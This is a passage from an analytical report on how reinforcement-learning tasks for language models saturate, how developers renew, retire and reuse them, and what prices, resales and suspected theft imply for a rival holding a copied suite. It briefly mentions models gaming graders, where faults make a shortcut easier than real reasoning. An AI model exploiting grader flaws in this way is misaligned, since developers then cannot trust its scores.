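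Finding the rare failures took 3.3 billion tokens, and choosing where to cut them took another 1.9 billion. Kim and colleagues estimate that simple shortcuts would reduce these figures to 0.64 and 0.11 billion. Cutting every wrong answer at its halfway point, without any measurement, still gave a score of 44.3. Agent tasks would probably take more work, because the developer would also have to restore the files and running programs to their state at the cut.

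### Hints for tasks that are too hard

Hints can make a task that is too hard useful for training. Xia and colleagues propose a method that uses hints only when all eight of a model's attempts at a question fail. A second model reads the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, then writes four hints. The model in training makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the most useful group of eight replaces the failed group. Both models learn during training, so the hints can change as the mistakes change.

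A hint can reveal too much of the solution. For the calendar bug, "check how the code handles leap years" leaves most of the repair to the model. "Return 28 February when the new year has no 29th" is nearly the whole fix, and a model that succeeds with it may learn little about solving such bugs alone.

To discourage hints like this, Xia and colleagues measure how much more likely a successful attempt is with the hint than without it. They call the average difference in log-probability the hint reliance, ρ, and prove that

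pass rate without the hint ≥ pass rate with the hint × exp(−ρ)

If the model passes half the time with a hint and ρ is 1, it must already pass at least 18% of the time without one. If ρ is 5, the formula guarantees only 0.3%. The second model earns more for hints that produce mixed groups with low reliance. In practice, the software divides reliance by the length of the attempt, so the reward still favors low reliance but the formula's guarantee no longer holds.

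Xia and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 maths questions. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks, on which the models received no hints.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Hints from an outside teacher | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Hints the model writes for itself | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| Learned hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
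| Learned hints with the penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Learned hints raised scores by about three points over ordinary GRPO for both models, while hints from an outside teacher gave no improvement. However, each training step with learned hints took 3.8 times as long as ordinary GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the stronger Qwen model, which had fewer failed groups that needed hints. The comparison doesn't equalise computing time, so ordinary GRPO might have closed some of the gap with a longer run or larger groups.

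Hints let a developer start using a task earlier, but once the model can pass without help, the task saturates like any other.

### Ranking attempts with equal scores

Eight successful repairs of the calendar bug may differ in quality. One could change two lines and explain why, while another rewrites half the file. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a learning signal from such differences. It uses the ordinary grader when a group has mixed results. When all eight attempts pass or all fail, a large language model compares them two at a time and chooses the better one or declares a tie.

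Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 judgements. To save time, the software compares each new attempt with only the best, middle and worst so far, which takes at most 18. It then gives each attempt a strength, chosen so that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, long used for ranking from paired comparisons. It has the same form as the lag model's formula for pass rates, with a competing attempt's strength in place of the task's difficulty. The software rescales the strengths to between zero and one and uses them as rewards.

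Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI this way, with a 685-billion-parameter model as the main judge. The trained model averaged 53.9 on six maths, science and code benchmarks, compared with 46.3 with the ordinary grader alone. About 43% of groups went to the judge. Because training no longer discarded these groups, it needed about half as many attempts per step, and each step took 27% less time. That saving doesn't account for the computing power needed to run the judge.

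The scores don't show how much of the gain came from saturated questions, because the judge ranked both groups in which every attempt failed and groups in which every attempt passed. The all-fail groups were more common early in training, and the all-pass groups became more common later.

One of the published examples shows how a model can still learn from a saturated question. Two attempts correctly counted nine functions with a given property, and the judge preferred the one that explained why no others qualified. In the other, less reassuring example, the correct answer was 27 and both attempts were wrong. The judge chose an answer of 20 over an unsupported guess of 41, partly because 20 was closer, and praised the chosen attempt for finding a pattern that was false.

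Ranking therefore trains the model, which already gets the saturated task right, to produce the kind of answer that the judge prefers. This is valuable if the judge detects faults that the grader misses, such as an untidy repair that will cause trouble later. But rescaling gives the best attempt a reward of one and the worst a reward of zero even if they are almost equally good, which creates the same problem as timing noise in the speed task described earlier.

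Zhou and colleagues haven't tested the method on agents that use tools. Even for maths, they showed the judge only the model's written solutions, because a pair of complete reasoning records could exceed 160,000 tokens.

### Adding requirements to open-ended tasks

Open-ended work such as writing an email has no single correct answer, so a judging model usually scores it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Attempts at a task rarely tie exactly when scored from 0 to 100, but their scores can still be too close together for the model being trained to learn much. In that case, the developer can add criteria to the rubric, rewrite the task, or keep the task and add a requirement.

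*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. In the paper's own method, a larger model acts as a tutor. Before each pass through the requests, the tutor compares two of the smaller model's responses to each request. If it finds them equally good, it adds one requirement to the request and matching criteria to the rubric.

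One request was for a friendly email telling an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. All eight responses scored 100. The tutor then added a requirement that the email name the company policy. The average on the original criteria fell to 92.5, and scores differed clearly between responses. But the request hadn't given the policy's name, and one response that scored 100 left a placeholder for it, so a new requirement can separate the scores without testing anything very important.

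The average score on three instruction-following benchmarks was 49.1 before training and 50.5 after training with fixed requests and rubrics. Adding criteria during training raised the average to 51.0, as did rewriting requests during training. Adding requirements raised it to 52.0, but training took 15% longer than with fixed requests. Another method made requests harder once, before training, without checking what the model found easy, and it scored only 50.2. These differences are small and come from one training run per method, but the method that added requirements also had the highest average when a second model did the judging.

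The tutor also judged more of the same tasks too easy for stronger models. At the first check, it found 8.1% of the requests too easy for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 25.8% for one with 1.7 billion and 40.5% for one with 4 billion.

This method creates a slightly different task each time, so it may renew a task more than once. The tutor added an average of 0.83 requirements per request over three passes, and only 6% of requests received a new one in every pass. Three passes are too few to show how many requirements the tutor can add before a request becomes artificial.

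### Generating harder tasks

A developer can also write a program that produces tasks. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built RLVE-Gym, a suite of 400 environments that generate tasks, including sorting, multiplication, Sudoku and calculus. Each environment has a problem generator, a grader and a difficulty setting. Training starts at the easiest level. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level in use, the software adds a harder one, and it eventually drops the easiest levels.

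Sorting is a simple example. The generator picks random numbers, and the task gets harder as it picks more of them. The model must put the numbers in order without running any code. The grader sorts the same numbers with an ordinary program and compares the results.

The table shows three difficulty settings with illustrative list lengths and error rates. The calculation assumes that the model has the same small chance of misplacing each number. The mixed-group figures are for groups of eight.

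| Numbers to sort | Pass rate with 1% errors | Mixed groups | Pass rate with 0.1% errors | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 99.5% | 4% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 98% | 15% |
| 80 | 45% | 99% | 92% | 47% |

At an error rate of 1%, lists of five numbers are too easy for the model, but it can still learn a lot from longer lists. Once the error rate falls to 0.1%, it passes each of the three settings more than 90% of the time. The model would then have little left to learn from a fixed collection of these tasks, but the generator could produce lists of about 690 numbers, which the model would sort correctly half the time and the same grader could still check.

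Zeng and colleagues compared ways of setting problem difficulty while training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication. When they fixed the difficulty at the two lowest levels, the share of useful problems, meaning those the model solved on some attempts but not others, eventually fell to zero. When they drew problems from a very wide range of difficulty, some stayed useful throughout, but many were too easy or too hard at any given time. The share of useful problems stayed highest when they adjusted the difficulty during training.

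They also applied the method to a model that had stopped improving after its developers trained it for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on those problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on RLVE-Gym raised it by 3.37 points. This is good evidence that the model could still learn and that the old problems were limiting its progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjustable difficulty, because RLVE-Gym also introduced hundreds of new kinds of problem, and a fixed set of new problems might have produced part of the gain.

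The variety of environments matters too. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, each increase improved results on 50 environments that the models had not seen. A single generator can make unlimited sorting problems, but a model that has learned to sort carefully may learn little else from them. Adjusting difficulty therefore does more to keep scores from saturating than to give the model new things to learn.

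Difficulty settings are also harder to build for realistic work. Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that solving a harder problem requires the ability to solve the easier ones. Longer lists meet this requirement, but the calendar bug has no obvious equivalent. A generator could plant bugs that involve more files, but some would be tedious without being difficult. Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* applies the approach to tasks closer to office work, in which shopping agents must find suitable products, fill a cart and return the right item.

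### What a thief would need

No known study has tested these methods on a stolen task suite, so how much they would help a thief can only be inferred. Their requirements differ, but all of them require new attempts at the task. For agent work, a thief would need the simulated software in working order, not just a list of instructions.

| Method | Needed from the suite | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
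| Partial wrong attempts | Tasks and graders | Failures by the model in training |
| Learned hints | Tasks, graders and reference solutions | A second model to train, and several times the computing time per step |
| Ranking | Tasks, graders and reference answers | A large judging model |
| Added requirements | Tasks and rubrics | A model to compare responses and write requirements |
| Adjustable difficulty | Generators and their graders | Engineering skill, if the thief wants new kinds of task |

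A thief who had the reference answers might not need the graders. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, the judge ranked every group and the ordinary grader played no part in the rewards. The average score was 51.6, lower than with the judge and grader together but higher than with the grader alone. Two smaller public models also gave better results as judges than the grader alone, so the judge need not be secret.

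The methods are public, so a lack of computing power is likely to be a greater obstacle than a lack of knowledge. A rival with little computing power to spare might be unable to use hints that triple the time per step, or to run a judge many times the size of its own model. Renewing tasks can in principle keep a suite useful for longer for both developers, but the owner may gain more time from it.

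The two would also need different kinds of renewal. In the lag model with r = 1, a task that the owner passes 99% of the time is still in the useful band for a rival four months behind, so the rival can train on it unchanged.

The rival could later use partial wrong attempts to keep using the task for longer. If these attempts kept tasks useful up to a pass rate of 99% instead of 70%, the useful band would widen from 4.7 to 8.5 units, and shelf life at r = 0.4 would rise from 12 to 21 months for either developer. This estimate is optimistic, since the second round of Kim and colleagues' experiment added so little.

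Hints would matter more to the rival at first, because it may almost never solve the owner's newest tasks. If hints made tasks useful at a pass rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, the rival could start on them almost six months earlier with r = 0.4, or just over two months earlier with r = 1. That would make the newest part of a stolen suite more valuable to a weaker developer than the lag model suggests. However, Xia and colleagues did not test hints on the kind of question Chen and colleagues called unlearnable.

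Stolen trajectories could be a cheaper way to help a rival's model learn tasks that are too hard for it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier methods that give a model part of a correct solution to a hard question and let it finish. A rival could use the owner's successful repairs this way, starting its model near the end of a repair and moving the starting point back as the model improves. The owner's failed attempts would probably be less useful, because the rival's model may make different mistakes.

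The rival should be careful with tasks that the owner has already made harder. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* tested using a larger model's responses, instead of the trained model's own, to decide which requests received new requirements. This raised the share of requests changed from 28% to 47%, and the result was no better than choosing requests at random. The differences were small, but they suggest that a rival should go back to the original tasks and adjust them for its own model. If the owner had only added requirements, the rival could recover the original tasks by removing them.

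A task generator should stay useful longer than a fixed list of tasks, both for its owner and for a rival who steals it. The rival could start at the easiest level and adjust the difficulty based on its own model's results. It wouldn't need the owner's difficulty records, and the gap in ability between the two models would matter much less. Unlike a copied list, the generator would also keep producing new problems after the rival lost access to the owner's systems. Leaked answers would do less damage because the next problem would be different, but a fault in the grader could affect every problem the generator made.

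Zeng and colleagues released the code for RLVE-Gym, which has already been used in training a released model, ZAYA1-8B. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 further types of task with adjustable difficulty. Because puzzle generators like these are already public, stealing one would save a rival little work. A generator of realistic office or software tasks would be harder to replace. When Zeng and colleagues had leading language models write environments without human help, the models struggled to produce clear instructions, varied problems and reliable graders.

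## What developers and suppliers say about retiring and reusing tasks

Developers can renew only some of the tasks their models have learned to solve, so they also need rules for when to stop using the others. Published training reports describe such rules in some detail, but most of these reports come from developers of small or openly released models, because closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they choose tasks. Information about those laboratories' practices comes mainly from anonymous interviews, industry analysts and companies that sell environments.

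### Measuring difficulty again during training

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, explains why filtering tasks once is not enough. Before reinforcement learning, NAVER sampled several answers to each question from the starting model and dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. That selection went out of date as the model improved, so NAVER added a second filter, which removed questions from each training batch if the current model's answers were all right or all wrong. The report says this brought substantial further benefits but gives no figures.

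Filtering every batch means running attempts and then discarding many of them. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a less frequent check. The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters in several stages and filtered the tasks again between the main stages, using the latest version of the model. The model first answered without long reasoning, then again under conditions closer to those of training. In each round of filtering, Zyphra removed the easiest tasks, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved.

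When learning stalled, Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace the problem to one of three causes:

- The tasks were too easy.
- The tasks were effectively impossible within the limits on each attempt.
- Faults in the graders or data made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

They concluded that more training steps on the same tasks were an inefficient remedy.

Washbourne and colleagues base this diagnosis on experience rather than a controlled test. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on AIME 2026 from 68.3% to 89.1%, but they did not measure how much each stage or each round of filtering contributed.

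A task can also become too easy while the model is training on something else, because skills learned in one subject can carry over to another. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason to measure difficulty again before every stage.

Repeated measurement is expensive for long agent tasks, but developers have found ways to do less of it. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) used a pool of about 151,000 questions and filtered the unused ones again during training. Its check that a question was solvable could stop after the first success. For questions that required costly web searches, it had a strong model answer each one 32 times from memory and kept those with a success rate below 30%. This shows which questions need research, but not whether the model in training can do it.

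### Where developers set the limits

Published limits on pass rates vary widely. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, keeps tasks with pass rates from 10% to 80% over eight attempts, which means between one and six successes. *AgentOmnia* (2026) draws 5,000 tasks evenly from difficulty levels between 0% and 80%. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) also sets an upper limit of 80%, but lowers it to 40% for instruction-following tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA models, removes only the maths problems that a model always or never solved in its latest pass through the pool.

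| Source | Pass rates kept | When the developer measures them |
|---|---|---|
| *HyperCLOVA X THINK* | Above 0% and below 100% | Before training and in every batch |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Above 0% and below 100%, plus a few others | After each pass through the pool |
| *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* | Between 10% and 90% | Before each stage |
| *VeriGraph* | 10% to 80% | Before training |
| *AgentOmnia* | 0% to 80% | Before training |
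| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Above 0% and up to 80%, or 40% for instructions | Before training |
| Washbourne and colleagues | Up to 75% in the first stage | Before the stage, and again between main stages |
| *QUBRIC* | 20% to 50% | Before training |

Most of these limits determine whether a task enters training, not when it leaves. A task that the model solves 75% of the time when it enters may reach 100% a few steps later and stay in the pool until the next check. The low ceiling in *QUBRIC* partly allows for this, because its model learned the easier tasks almost immediately.

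The 2% and 70% limits in the lag model come from interviews by Barber and Denain, who spoke with nine of the 18 people and received written answers from the other nine. Several of the 18 wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These rules are not quite equivalent, because a task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128.

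Several interviewees gave the minimum for the lag model's useful band, but the maximum comes from only one, who said that a developer might discard a task at around 70% and move on to harder ones. Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't tell whether that comment describes a leading laboratory's practice or a supplier's impression of it.

The same person said a developer might want a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because models can learn from the ones at 0% after some training. But a start-up founder warned that a pass rate of 0% may mean the task is impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. *AgentOmnia* includes tasks at 0% and pairs every task with an example of a successful attempt. If the examples were sound, a rival that copied such a suite would know which unsolved tasks were worth keeping.

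The exact ceiling matters less than the floor. In the lag model, raising the ceiling from 70% to 80% keeps a task in use for about six weeks longer at r = 0.4 and two weeks longer at r = 1. Raising the floor from 2% to 10%, the minimum in two of the reports, delays a task's first use by about four months at r = 0.4.

That delay could greatly reduce the number of tasks a weaker rival can use. With a pass-rate floor of 10%, a rival four months behind could start only on tasks that the owner passes at least 36% of the time at r = 0.4, or 86% at r = 1. If the owner discarded tasks at 70%, the rival at r = 1 could at first use none of the owner's current tasks and would depend on the owner's archive. A rival that could run 64 or 128 attempts per task would have more tasks to choose from.

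### Keeping some easy tasks

Developers don't always discard a task once the model has learned it. After each pass through its maths problems, *Nemotron-Cascade* gave each solved problem a 1% chance of returning to the pool, because the model might forget how to solve it. Unsolved problems had a 10% chance, since the model might learn to solve them later. Returning so few solved problems kept some practice in the mixture and used little compute. About 90% of the training samples still gave a useful signal.

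NAVER saw some of this forgetting when it trained its model first on reasoning and then on human preferences, and the model became slightly worse at reasoning. The company then mixed reasoning tasks and preference data in every batch, which preserved the gains from both. For similar reasons, *AgentOmnia* took 10–20% of its reinforcement learning tasks from those the model had already seen during supervised fine-tuning.

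Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an Amazon model trained in eight successive stages and warn that later stages can undo earlier gains. The model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repository bugs, after the coding-agent stage and 65.6% after two further stages on search and human preferences. The 2.2-point drop may be chance, but keeping a few coding tasks in the later stages might prevent losses of this kind.

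Another reason to keep tasks with high pass rates is that they can teach a model to be concise, even though they no longer teach it much else. Zyphra gave its model extra reward for short correct answers, and made this reward larger on tasks that the model solved more often.

### Reuse within a run and between runs

Suppliers count different things when they talk about reuse, so their statements can seem contradictory. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), who work for the environment seller Mechanize, estimate that the computing for one task costs $2,400 over its lifetime. They assume that each run makes 64 attempts at the task and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, which comes to $480 at $15 per million tokens. They also assume that a developer uses the task in five runs across research and production.

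Erdil and colleagues assumed the five reuses rather than measuring them, and they call the figure conservative. Mechanize also has an interest in the result, because a high lifetime computing cost supports its argument that developers should pay more for each task. The token price is what customers pay to use a model, so it probably overstates the developer's own cost.

In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion, Erdil says that a typical run uses a single task "maybe a couple of times", because too much repetition leaves too little variety for the model to learn skills that carry over to other work. A task could still be used in five runs. If it appeared twice in each, it would have ten groups of attempts, and the lifetime cost in the estimate would double to $4,800.

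Zyphra's figures also suggest that it repeated tasks only a few times within a run. If each step used one batch of 128 tasks, the first stage could have trained the model on only about a third of its 84,604 tasks. The main stage on maths and code made about 2.6 passes through 18,656 tasks, then about 4.9 passes through a second set of 12,092. These counts leave out tasks that the software sampled but discarded because every attempt got the same score. None of these stages included long agent tasks, and the number of passes could be different for those.

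Reusing a task in several training runs doesn't show that it stays useful as models improve. Researchers often start several runs from the same version of a model to compare training methods. A task that the model mastered in the first run is then just as hard at the start of the second. Five such runs could happen within a few weeks. Reuse on the next generation of models would be better evidence that a task lasts, but Erdil and colleagues don't say how many of their five reuses involve a new generation.

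*Nemotron-Cascade* offers some evidence that one set of tasks can serve models of different ability. NVIDIA started all its experiments with the same set of maths problems and, for each model, filtered out those that were too easy or too hard. The set as a whole remained useful, although no single model needed all of it.

Whole types of task can become too easy for the best models. Erdil says companies used to be able to take simple coding tasks from public repositories and grade them with the projects' own tests, but that this no longer works because models follow specific instructions too well. His example is changing the maximum length of a password from eight characters to 16. Mechanize sells more elaborate tasks, so it benefits if customers believe simple ones are obsolete. Poolside was still training on tasks from repository commits in 2026, which suggests such tasks remain useful to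 at least some developers.

### Software that outlasts its tasks

The clearest claim that developers reuse environments across model generations is about simulated websites. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research company SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites to train its agent. They say developers buy such a site once and reuse it for future models. They don't identify a source for this claim, and OpenAI hasn't published an account confirming it.

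The claim is plausible because the same website can support both easy and hard tasks. A developer with a copy of a food delivery site could first ask a model to order one meal. Once the model can do that reliably, the developer could ask it to order for ten people with different allergies within a budget. The second task needs new instructions and a new grader, but the menus, prices and checkout page can stay the same.

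Developers can also combine old software into longer tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe joining a copy of the messaging service Slack to a web browser and a code editor. A simulated colleague could then message the model halfway through its work to request a change. Developers can reuse a code repository by first making tasks from real past changes and then planting new bugs in the same code. However, one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful at all.

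DeepSeek's training platform separates the parts of an environment that change at different rates. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers: a base image with the operating system and common software, a workspace with one task's code and the packages it needs, and toolkits with programs that the company updates often, such as the one that connects the model to its tools. If each environment were stored as a single file, every toolkit update would require rebuilding all the environments that included that toolkit. With separate layers, DeepSeek rebuilds only the toolkit and combines it with the existing workspaces.

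In one week in early 2026, containers on DeepSeek's platform used 11,266 base images for 102,171 workspaces, or about nine workspaces per image. Its small virtual machines used two base images for 53,590 workspaces. These counts, which include both training and evaluation, show that many tasks share the same underlying software. They don't show how long DeepSeek keeps a task or whether it reuses tasks on later models.

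A thief who knew which files the tasks needed could copy far less than the platform's whole collection. The environments in use that week took up more than 130 terabytes, but in a sample of container images for five programming languages, running programs read only 4–13% of the data. DeepSeek also found that a 30-terabyte set, with duplicates removed, covered the files that 70% of container tasks needed.

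### Old attempts as new training material

The best documented form of reuse is training on stored attempts. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save attempts from earlier runs and use them in later stages, such as mid-training, in which a model continues its original training on selected text. They cite a coding model from Meta as an example. Barber and Denain also report that developers use successful attempts in mid-training, although one interviewee said that this use might not yet be a reason to buy an environment.

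Developers also train on attempts by other companies' models. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Amazon's model on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets without generating new answers. Some of the datasets contained attempts by models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI. About 549,000 examples, or 6% of the total, recorded coding agents at work, but these made up 20% of the text that the model learned to produce.

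After this fine-tuning alone, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for the original developer's fully trained release of the same base model. It did worse on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, scoring 68.2% against 73.9%. These scores don't show how much any one dataset contributed. Chang and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the tests, but acknowledge that some leakage may remain.

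Some of the attempts came from models released in 2024, such as DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Mixtral-8x22B. The inclusion of these attempts in a 2026 recipe shows that developers still use trajectories long after better models have appeared, though it doesn't prove that the attempts helped.

Zyphra also turned stored attempts into new tasks. It cut several earlier solutions to a problem down to their final parts, then asked the model to read them and write a better solution. The earlier solutions came from stronger models and from previous versions of Zyphra's own model. During reinforcement learning, the ordinary grader scored the new solution. A rival could use a stolen archive in the same way, even if some of the attempts had failed.

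### How long each part lasts

Developers can retire tasks quickly and still reuse much of a suite, because its parts wear out for different reasons.

| Part | What developers or analysts report | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Developers remove tasks as pass rates rise, bring a few back, and use the same pool in several experiments | A task that one developer retires can still suit a weaker model |
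| Simulated software | Analysts say that developers reuse copied websites for later models, and DeepSeek updates shared software separately from tasks | Good software can outlast many sets of tasks, until the real product changes too much |
| Grader | Suppliers revise graders many times, and Zyphra reused tests and reference programs in new kinds of task | A general grader can outlast its tasks, but stronger models may expose new faults |
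| Difficulty record | Developers measure pass rates again as the model improves | Old records can still help a rival sort the tasks, but not set exact limits |
| Trajectory | Developers use old attempts in later training, including attempts by other companies' models | An attempt is useful until the model learning from it can do as well |

There is little evidence on graders. Zyphra started with programming problems that came with correct programs, test cases and sometimes incorrect programs. It could turn each problem into tasks where the model had to predict a program's output, rebuild a program from examples, or find an input that exposed a mistake. Zyphra could therefore use the same correct programs and test cases to check several skills after the original problem had become easy.

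But a grader can stop being good enough as models improve. Washbourne and colleagues found that small grading errors mattered more near saturation, as the earlier arithmetic suggests. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from gaming a grader. A rival that stole the finished grader would get the benefit of that work.

Records of a task's difficulty probably stay accurate for the shortest time. A new toolkit that gives the model a better way to search files, for example, can change the pass rate even if the model and the task stay the same. A record that a person has solved the task stays valid much longer, because it shows that the task is possible whichever model attempts it. A rival whose own model has never solved the task might find that record more useful than the owner's latest pass rates.

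## Prices, resales and a breach as evidence of lasting value

If the lag model is roughly right, a suite that a leading developer has finished with should still be worth money to a developer further behind. The market for environments allows a rough check, because some suppliers sell to both. No known record tracks the price of a single suite as it ages, so the evidence is indirect: what developers pay for new tasks, what they pay for exclusive access, who buys the environments that suppliers sell more than once, and what happened after a breach at one supplier.

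### Prices for new tasks

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task costs $20,000. For simulated software, Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

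Some estimates are far higher. In notes on the AI industry, bayesiansapien (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $10 million on single environments, though he may be counting a large collection of tasks as one environment.

These prices mostly reflect the cost of making a task and how much the buyer wants it now. A supplier has to pay an engineer or a lawyer to write the task, and someone else to check that a model can't fool the grader. A developer might pay the same $1,000 for a task that will teach its model a lot in three weeks as for one that will teach it a little at a time for two years.

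The prices limit how much a rival could save by stealing tasks. If computing costs $2,400 over a task's lifetime, as Mechanize estimated, the purchase price is only about 8% of the combined cost for a $200 task and 45% for a $2,000 task. The rival would still have to pay for the computing, which is the larger expense in both cases.

### What the exclusivity premium measures

A supplier can sell a task exclusively to one developer or to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much. At least three other factors affect this premium, so it isn't a clean measure of how long an environment stays valuable.

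One possible reason for the premium on exclusive tasks is that the supplier loses income from resales. If a supplier could sell a $1,000 task to five developers, selling it to only one would mean giving up $4,000, so the supplier would want about $5,000 even if the buyer didn't care who else had the task. Lost resales could therefore explain the whole premium. But if only two developers would have bought the task, lost resales would explain a price of only $2,000, and the buyer would be paying the other $2,000 to $3,000 for something else.

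The rest could pay for keeping the task from rivals, or for secrecy, since a developer's orders reveal what it is trying to improve. Barber and Denain list secrecy among the reasons developers build environments in-house. Kourabi and Patel report that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, after Meta absorbed most of it. The laboratories didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most.

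If tasks stayed useful for less time, the premium for exclusivity could fall, rise or stay the same. With a useful life of six months instead of three years, the exclusive and non-exclusive prices might both fall by the same proportion, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio could also fall, because a supplier with less time to find other buyers gives up less by selling to only one. It could rise if buyers cared more about keeping rivals out during the short period when the task was most useful.

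In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Dagher (2026) interprets the premium as a sign of how much advantage a developer gains from data that others don't have. That advantage may partly explain the premium, but a founder's price for keeping a rival out today is weak evidence of what that rival would gain from the tasks a year later.

### What Chinese laboratories buy

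A Chinese developer that buys from the same suppliers as OpenAI and Anthropic is the closest real case to a rival with a copied suite of environments. The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. *The $500M Side Door*, an account of the investigation in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, attributes the estimate to two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general. Forbes gave no separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

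Known sales account for only a small part of the estimated total. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) gives Forbes's figures for two suppliers. AfterQuery has at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese laboratories. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them, when its annualized revenue was reaching $2 billion. That would be about $40 million a year, for a combined total of roughly $90 million. Other suppliers, such as Surge AI, may account for much of the rest, or the estimate may be too high.

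Even if all $500 million went to environments, it would be modest by American standards. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a single year.

Some of the money buys off-the-shelf data sets, which a supplier can sell to many customers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition, describes them as especially profitable for that reason. It also says that buying ready-made data lets Chinese laboratories skip months of development and testing.

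Purchases by Chinese laboratories are evidence of lasting value only if American models trained on the same tasks. Roko's Basilisk describes suppliers that build a data set for one laboratory and then resell it, and others that use methods developed on custom projects to make a separate standard package. A Chinese laboratory that buys a resold set is in much the same position as a rival with a stolen copy. One that buys a separate package gets new tasks made by experienced people.

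In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported seeing data that showed Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk named nine American companies that work with Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied and doesn't establish that all nine sold environments.

The trade seems likely to grow. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

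### Why sellers hurry and buyers want proven products

ChinaTalk gives two reasons for suppliers to sell an environment to as many customers as possible, as soon as possible. A second copy costs almost nothing to make, and the environment loses value as models improve and spread. Its example is an environment for making PowerPoint slides. Eventually, a developer could ask GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, to make good slides for the developer's own model to imitate, or even to build a new slide-making environment.

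In this example, a cheap substitute reduces an environment's value at least as much as saturation does, and a developer that is behind its competitors gets no extra time before a public substitute becomes available.

Suppliers' hurry to sell is, on its own, only weak evidence that environments lose their usefulness quickly. When copies are nearly free, a supplier has good reason to sell quickly even if the product would last for decades, because a competitor may reach the customer first.

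Chinese laboratories also want products that have already worked for others. They have reportedly bought exactly the same ones as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those are good, according to ChinaTalk. Faulty environments are common, and testing them takes time and computing power. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google, as saying that broken environments "will make our models worse". Surge appeals to the same worry by advertising environments made by the experts behind its work for leading laboratories.

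ChinaTalk argues that buying proven products saves a lot of computing power, and cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of reinforcement learning time. But the buyer can skip only the trial runs, because it still has to run its own model through the tasks to train on the environment.

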